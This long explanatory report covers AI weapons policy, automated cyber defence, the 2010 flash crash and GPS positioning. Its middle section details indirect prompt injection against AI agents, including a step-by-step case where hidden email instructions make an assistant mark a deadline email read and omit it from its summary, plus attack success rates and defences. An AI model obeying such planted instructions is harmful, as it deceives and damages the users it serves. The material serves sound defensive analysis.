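On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. Annual review is sensible because these weapons change so quickly. The memorandum also tells agencies to speed up their use of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

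It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it requires agencies to put them through "rigorous security and functionality measures". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

The memorandum addresses subversion more directly than deception. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which US forces depend. Robustness, by contrast, means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Those circumstances could include an enemy's decoys, but they could also include a sandstorm, so a testing office looking for an easy way to meet the definition could test for sandstorms instead of decoys. The 2023 directive's phrase about adaptive adversaries makes that choice harder to justify.

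#### Could an enemy provoke an accident?

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that weakening the reviews could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might cause such incidents on purpose (Gallego, 2026). US forces abroad depend on other governments for bases and permission to fly over their territory. If an American weapon killed civilians in one of those countries, its government might withdraw that permission. An enemy who could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon would therefore have a strong reason to do so.

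He offered no example of an enemy trying this, and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility. But the reasoning is sound, and it means red teams should try to make a weapon hit the wrong thing as well as try to make it miss. A rare failure is also more dangerous if an enemy can trigger it, because they could save the attack for a moment when the loss of a base would matter most.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official replied to such worries that, because of Directive 3000.09, the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive's text does not appear to support this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. A person can exercise judgment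 by deciding where and when to switch on such a weapon, without seeing any of its targets. Even a person who approves each target may be relying on the same false information as the weapon.

#### Has the new version appeared?

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text. Until it does, that text is the best available guide to the rules, although officials may already be working from drafts.

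In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that would put some of those rules into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". It would also require fail-safe mechanisms, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses.

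That collection might be as useful as the standard. Patriot's identification problems had shown up in exercises for years, and a shared record makes such a pattern harder to ignore. It could also help investigators notice when several apparent accidents have the same hostile cause.

Liang reports that the Senate draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The shorter House version required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues in doing so, but left more of the details up to it.

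On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the act. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. Neither was law yet, so the releases gave the Senate committee's standard no legal force. The headings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, an alternative route for testing some programmes, and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships.

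#### Who would run the tests?

A legal standard has little effect without people to apply it. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks major weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46, saying that much of its work was redundant. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

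The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so testing would continue after the cut, but the cut threatens the independent check on whether those tests were realistic. A service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to prefer an easy opponent, so someone outside the programme has to notice if the decoys look nothing like the warhead. An adaptive adversary makes this work harder, because the office would have to keep reassessing weapons.

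Congress has barred the secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### The case for faster fielding

Supporters of fielding automated weapons quickly have a good argument, and the evidence from Ukraine supports it. Delay can kill people, just as a faulty weapon can, because a base without a working defence against drones stays exposed while testing continues. In Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

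Slow testing can also produce worse evidence. If a test takes a year and the enemy changes its jammers every few months, the final results will be out of date. Fielding a small number of weapons early shows how a real enemy responds, which no red team can fully imitate.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon plans a new command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, with a first working version by October 2027. Part of the command's stated mission is to "operationalize adaptation". If that means updating weapons as fast as an enemy changes its countermeasures, it could improve resistance to attack more than another round of tests before fielding would.

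A short test can be better than either a long test or none. Suppose a new drone will be useful for 12 weeks from today, after which the enemy's next jammer will defeat it whatever happens. There is a 50% chance that it has a weakness the enemy would find after one week of use. Fielding it at once gives an average of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 useful weeks. An eight-week test that finds and fixes any weakness leaves only four. If a red team with current jammers could do the same job in one week, 11 useful weeks would remain.

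The argument also depends on who suffers when the weapon fails. An army can reasonably field a cheap attack drone early and improve it in use, because a drone that loses its target and crashes in an empty field costs only a few hundred dollars, and the army learns something about the enemy's jammers. The case for early fielding is weaker for an air-defense battery that can shoot down airliners or friendly jets. Its first serious failure may kill people who never agreed to the risk, and may lead commanders to switch off its automatic mode just when they need it.

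## How far can AI agents be trusted with content written by strangers?

An attacker may be able to misdirect an AI agent that sorts someone's email just by sending an email, without the transmitter needed to misdirect a drone. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act for a user as well as answer questions, for example by searching an inbox, sending a message or running code. Much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met. In prompt injection, one of these people puts instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

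Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, has worked on commercial products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. If t₁ to tₙ are the tokens it has received so far, it calculates

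P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

An AI model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one list of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts priority, but the markers are tokens too, and a stranger can write something that resembles them. Attackers often write text that imitates new rules from the developer or the model's own reasoning.

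Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models allow no such remedy, because they do not distinguish data from instructions. David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its authority.

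Prompt injection is deception, not subversion, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It exploits the fact that the model is supposed to follow instructions in ordinary language.

### From a request to a wrong action

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example with an email assistant:

1. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails.
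2. The assistant calls a tool that fetches the inbox. One email concerns a critical deadline. Another looks like marketing, but a stranger has hidden instructions to the assistant in it.
3. The tool returns the text of the emails, which joins the user's request in the model's input.
4. The model follows the stranger's instructions. It marks the deadline email as read and leaves it out of its summary.
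5. The user reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Marking an email as read is a routine part of this job, so a rule against unusual actions would not have prevented the mistake. The user has no reason to suspect anything. A log of the assistant's actions would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

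### Good at the task, poor at resisting

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public competition to attack AI agents. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules. The attackers eventually got every model to perform every behaviour the organisers had targeted.

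They did much better when they hid their instructions in outside material than when they typed them to the agent directly. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the gap was 36.8% to 4.2%. (These rates are per session rather than per attempt, which is probably why they are mostly higher than 3.4%.)

Afterwards the organisers picked 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. One try was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them in most models.

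Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition that tested only instructions hidden in outside material. An attack usually had to cause the harmful action and stay hidden from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% in about 12,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% in about 19,600 attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

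Ability at ordinary tasks did not reliably predict these rates. The models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Participants got Gemini to carry out each of the 37 harmful actions in the main rounds at least once, but got Opus 4.5 to carry out only 13.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates average over participants of very different skill, so they may understate what the best attackers can do.

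Low success rates certainly understate what an attacker can do after finding an attack that works. When researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average to find the first working attack. The same text might then work on half of the users whose agents are in the same situation.

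Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the competition, whereas none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much less resistant model, worked on Opus. Attackers who don't know which model an agent uses therefore have reason to develop their attacks on the most resistant model they can find.

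### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's cards are useful here because they give success rates for a stated number of attempts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat on the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, and from The Decoder on the Opus 5 card of July 2026.

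| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older test | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older test | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
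| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's 2026 test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's 2026 test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's 2026 test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's 2026 test | 15 | 2.0% |

The two Gray Swan tests use different attacks, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% overstates the progress. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% looks real because both figures come from the same test.

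Opus 4.6's resistance depended heavily on the setting. It resisted 200 attempts in one environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded on a graphical interface. There, the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, it would have reached that level after eight. This suggests that the weakness was concentrated in particular scenarios. Some probably failed almost at once and others hardly ever, as with the expenses program that had one badly configured department.

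Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. This is still a very good result, although its strength depends on how many tries the attacker had at each scenario.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of two older models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had presented this decline under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, because a model can improve against one set of attacks and get worse against another. Someone choosing an agent therefore needs results for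 the setting in which they will use it.

OpenAI's results show the same gap between direct and hidden instructions that appeared in the 2025 competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came through the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content. Cross reports that in October OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. Comparing 97.13% with Anthropic's figures requires knowing the number of attempts behind it. If it means that each attempt has a 2.87% chance of success, 24 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

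OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic said in September that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were its most resistant models yet on an external test of hidden instructions. Both companies released successors in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The percentages above can't be assumed to apply to these newer models, because a change in training can make a model more or less resistant.

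Outsiders still report successful attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, a security company, designed the benchmark and so has an interest in the result, but one genuine success is enough to show that a model is not immune.

Some alarming figures in the press do not come from attacks. For example, the headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) includes the claim that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The assessment behind it scored 100 agents on how exposed they were, how much damage they could do and what controls they had. The 11% is the share that combined high exposure with strong controls.

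### Do more capable models resist better?

On the evidence so far, more capable models resist attacks only slightly better than less capable ones. Across the 13 models in the later competition, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success rate was −0.31, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. With so few models, this correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3), but the true link could also be stronger than it appears.

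The 2025 organisers reached a similar conclusion. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and considerably more capable, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

The link between capability and resistance to attack may be closer among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. These models probably had similar safety training, which makes the comparison fairer. But Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 on Gray Swan's test, even though Anthropic does not consider Opus 5 the more capable model overall.

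That difference was less than one percentage point, and some of it may be noise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed by 0.2 points, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Still, the overall pattern suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable it is, so upgrading to a more capable model may not make an agent safer with strangers' emails.

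### Training, filters and confirmation

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. This requires no extra effort from users when they run the agent, and it probably explains much of the recent improvement. However, the model cannot ignore all such instructions, because people often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. A user might ask it to fill in a form according to the notes at the top, or to install a program by following its manual. The model therefore has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

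Filters look for suspicious text before the model reads it. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and Nasr and colleagues got past more sophisticated detectors too. Filters also block harmless messages. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also blocks 1% of other emails. It will block about 110 harmless emails for every attack it stops.

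Monitoring an agent's actions may work better than screening what it reads. David C points out that attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal them early. Monitoring is less effective against an attacker who has practised on their own copy of the agent.

Asking the user to confirm each important action adds a human check, with the weaknesses described earlier. The user has a fair chance of noticing a problem if ordinary software displays the exact action, such as marking an email titled "Contract deadline" as read. But if the model writes the description, the attacker may be able to influence that too, so the user might see only a harmless-sounding phrase such as "tidy the inbox".

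### Separating the plan from the reading

None of these defences is guaranteed to stop an attack that nobody has tried. A guarantee requires something outside the model to limit what it can do. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger cannot send email from your account, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to either.

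CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a more flexible way to separate the user's instructions from strangers' text. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the restaurant address in Ana's latest email and send it to Ben. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A first language model, which can plan actions, reads the user's request but never sees the email. It writes a short program that fetches Ana's latest email, extracts the address and sends it to Ben.
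2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs to extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second language model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer in the required form.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who is allowed to see it. Anything calculated from the address inherits these labels.
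5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow Ben to receive information from this email but require the user's approval for anyone else.

If an attacker has hidden instructions in Ana's email, only the second model reads them, and it cannot add a line to the program. The message still goes to Ben, because his name came from the user. This protection requires a correctly working interpreter and a sensible policy, but neither model has to recognise the attack.

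The attacker can still make the second model return the wrong address, and Ben will then go to the wrong restaurant. CaMeL is much better at protecting the agent's choice of actions than at ensuring that what the agent reads is true. In the email assistant example, it could stop a stranger's text from adding the step that marks the deadline email as read. But if one model reads all the emails together and summarizes them, the summary could still leave out the deadline.

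Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office jobs, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL has the most difficulty with tasks where the plan depends on what a stranger wrote. If the user says "do whatever the plumber asked for by email", the first model cannot write the program without reading the email.

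The method needs an extension when agents pass work to one another, because text from a website can reach a second agent through the first. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes an extension by James Peters-Gill and colleagues, who reported in October 2026 that no attacks succeeded in a test with several agents. In a separate benchmark, average task success with the extension was 3.2 percentage points lower than when they protected each agent individually.

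### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that they can apply to almost any design, by limiting which permissions an agent holds at the same time. Within a single session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these:

- It processes input from people the user has no reason to trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
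- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email agent that could do all of these things. A spammer sends it hidden instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them. The theft requires every one of these abilities, so removing any one prevents it. The agent could read only emails from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no real data. Or it could keep its access to the whole inbox, but a person would have to check any draft to a recipient who hasn't been approved.

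The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how often the model resists an attack. It limits the harm a successful attack can do. However, many useful agents need all three permissions. Meta says that such an agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, but admits that users may approve a warning without reading it. It also expects that some popular uses, such as agents that run unsupervised in the background, will be difficult to fit within the rule.

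Whether an agent satisfies the rule depends on what counts as "sensitive". An agent that reads public comments and posts replies on a company's website may have no access to private data, so it seems to satisfy the rule, but an attacker could still get it to publish something false in the company's name. Meta accepts that the rule does not prevent less serious results such as misinformation in an answer, though these may still be serious for a user who misses a deadline because of a misleading summary.

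### Can anyone solve it, or only contain it?

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying of prompt injection that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". That October, Meta called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Its rule is still meant to apply only until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse such attacks. A security blogger was pleased to see Meta acknowledge the weakness in writing, and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said the problem could be fixed (mbgsec, *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025).

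Writing for the NCSC in December 2025, David C took the more pessimistic view that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should instead reduce its likelihood and impact. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. David C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and better defaults came only after years of break-ins. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

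In July 2026, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers. Anthropic's own figures do not support a broader claim, because 2.0% of attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's more general test. OpenAI continued to recommend containment, and its August guide, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), tells security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds.

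The NCSC's argument is strong against the claim that training alone can guarantee good behaviour. If a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, behaving well on millions of inputs does not prove that it will behave well on the next one. But the argument does not show that the failure rate must stay high. People also receive instructions and information in the same language, and most of them can ignore an advertisement that tells them to buy something. The argument also does not rule out a different kind of model that keeps instructions and data separate.

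Even without a guarantee, an agent could fail rarely enough that containment is not worthwhile. If the AgentDojo results are typical, CaMeL completes seven fewer tasks per hundred than an undefended agent. If one task in 100 contains an attack and 2% of attacks succeed against the undefended agent, it suffers one successful attack per 5,000 tasks. CaMeL would complete 350 fewer of those tasks. Assuming it stops every harmful attack, CaMeL is worth using if a successful attack costs more than those 350 tasks are worth, which is $350 at $1 per task. An agent that compares recipes would probably do better without it, but one that can send out a company's contracts clearly needs it. If attackers adapt and succeed 20% of the time, the threshold falls to $35.

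## What limits apply in cyber defence, financial markets and civil navigation?

A program that blocks intruders, trades shares or works out an aircraft's position often can't wait for someone to check its decisions, as an email agent usually can, because the situation would change first. People in these fields instead limit what the program can do, undo its mistakes or keep a backup.

### Blocking an attack automatically

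*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an AI defender that reads a network's logs and traffic. When it finds signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins, it can add firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords, cut a computer off from the network or set up decoys.

An opponent can deliberately trigger some of these responses, as with the login lockouts described earlier. Suppose a company's firewall blocks any internet address that sends it 100 suspicious messages in a minute. An attacker can cut the company off from its payment provider by sending 100 such messages within a minute, with the provider's address forged as the sender. This works only with traffic that needs no reply, because replies go to the real owner of the address. Well-documented cases are rare, perhaps because the victim sees only an outage and a rule that worked as written.

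The owner usually sets simple limits, such as listing addresses the program may never block, making every block expire after ten minutes, or letting the program isolate only a few computers an hour without asking a person. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes designs that refer high-impact actions to people, and notes that autonomous response has no formal safety guarantees against manipulation.

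A defender built on a language model is also exposed to prompt injection. Anyone can type instructions into the username box of a login page, and the failed login may record them in the log. The instructions could then reach a defender that holds administrator passwords, as the one in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did.

Testing these defenders is difficult even without such tricks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested autonomous defenders against an automated attacker called Lore on a simulated network. The simulated employees were one of the biggest threats, because they switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers thought this resembled real staff with poor security training, but they disabled the behaviour. Lore was also sometimes doing nothing, which the researchers noticed only because a defender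 that took no action was getting very good results.

### The reach of security software

Security software needs wide powers to stop a malicious program. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs in the kernel, the central part of Windows, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. A fault there can stop the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

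On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software an update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The update used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's automatic check had let the update through.

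CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices. Microsoft estimated that these were under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, the number of devices online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

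The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but an intruder who controlled the company's updates could have sent software of their choosing to the same machines just as quickly. Intruders had already done something similar in 2020, when they added a backdoor to updates of SolarWinds' network-management software and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

CrowdStrike's remedies included checking the number of inputs and releasing such updates in stages. If the first stage covers 1% of machines and the company then waits an hour, the same fault crashes about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Staging protects less well against subversion, because a backdoor can stay inactive until the last stage is complete. Staging also leaves the other 99% without the new protection for an hour, which matters if an attack is spreading.

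### Repairing software automatically

Software repair is safer to automate than blocking because a program can propose a patch for a person to approve. DARPA tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The share of planted flaws found had risen from 37% to 86% in a year. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time. *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), lists 25, of which the systems patched 12.

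Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept working throughout. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two rival teams' systems.

For security, the quality of the patches matters more than the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that even among the more accurate systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. They also tested two general-purpose repair tools, and 38% to 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check had errors that only experts noticed. Some of these patches blocked only the route to the flaw that the test input used. Such a patch will pass a test that replays the same input, but an adaptive adversary will look for another route.

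The organisers chose the flaws in advance, and no opponent adapted to the repair systems or tried to deceive them. The final therefore measured normal performance at a security task. AI models have improved much since then, so error rates are probably lower today, but attackers can also use the better models to find flaws.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Many trading programs base their decisions on the order book, which lists current offers to buy and sell at each price, and on trading volume. Neither directly measures how many buyers would remain if prices began to fall.

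On 6 May 2010 a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, such a program goes from selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new long-term buyers have appeared.

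Share indices, already down over 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Market makers, the firms obliged to quote prices continuously, had entered those prices as placeholders and never expected anyone to accept them.

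#### How much did Navinder Sarao contribute?

In April 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home near Heathrow Airport, of contributing to the crash. Sarao had been spoofing, which in markets means placing orders one intends to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand. His program kept large sell orders near the market price and moved them as the price moved, so other traders rarely got to accept them.

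According to the charges quoted by Themis Trading, Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders for more than two hours that day. CFTC (2015) put the pressure from them at close to $200 million. Suppose honest traders want to buy 750 contracts and sell 750. False orders to sell another 250, a quarter of the new sell side, raise the sellers' share of the book from 50% to 57%. A program that expects prices to fall when sell orders exceed buy orders would then sell, or lower the price it offers.

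Experts disagree about how much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash. The CFTC's expert, Terence Hendershott, concluded that they contributed to the imbalance and to the market conditions before the crash, as FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* reports. Fortune (2016) describes a millisecond-by-millisecond study, co-authored by the former securities regulator Joseph Grundfest, which found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. Sarao later settled, and a court imposed more than $38 million in penalties and repayments. He admitted in the settlement that he contributed to the imbalance, but such an admission is weak evidence of what moved the market.

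The two expert findings are compatible, since spoofing can contribute to a crash that it could not have caused alone. According to CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted successfully manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014. Only one of those days had a flash crash, so the spoofing was not enough by itself to cause one, though it may have made a fragile market somewhat worse.

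Authenticating the sender of each message would have protected the White Sands drone but not these trading programs, because the exchange could already identify the source of every order. Sarao's orders were genuine, but they gave the false impression that he wanted to sell.

#### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly reducing the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by about $136 billion, and recovered once the news agency and the White House denied the story. Programs that trade on news headlines probably accounted for much of the speed.

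The message would again have passed a check of its sender, because it came from the agency's real account. Waiting for a second source would have exposed it as false. But news is nearly always true, and when it is, a program that waits will lose to faster rivals, so its owner has little reason to make it wait.

### Why markets can pause and cancel

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. Under rules adopted after the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. The first two halts do not apply near the end of the day. At the time of the flash crash, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the crash did not reach.

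Individual stocks have their own limits. Soon after the crash, the SEC, which regulates US stock markets, said it was working with exchanges on trading pauses for stocks whose prices moved too far. For most large companies, the current rule sets a band of 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

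A trading pause gives buyers time to arrive and lets people check their data. During the flash crash, the futures exchange's automatic pause lasted only five seconds, and E-mini prices began to recover soon afterwards.

Exchanges can also cancel trades, because shares and money do not change hands immediately. In 2010 settlement took three days. On the evening of that year's flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60% away from their level at 2:40 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. An investor who had sold at 59% below that level had to bear the loss. Cancelling can also create new losses. If a trader bought a share for $1 and resold it for $20, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would still owe the buyer a share.

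These limits work best against large, sudden moves. A 7% threshold is not triggered by a 1% fall after a false tweet, or by the smaller price changes from which Sarao profited. The threshold also gives anyone who expects a halt a reason to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. The regulator suspended it after it closed the market on two of its first four days. An opponent who wanted a halt could try to start a rush to sell, though moving the whole US market by 7% would be very expensive.

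### How a receiver finds its position

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a trading halt, so its crew needs another way to navigate when satellite signals fail. A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts its own location and the time at which the signal left. The receiver compares that time with its clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, c. For satellite i the result is

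ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, |x − sᵢ| is the distance between them and b is the error in the receiver's clock. A clock error of a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to every measurement. The receiver has to find the three coordinates of x as well as b, so it needs at least four satellites.

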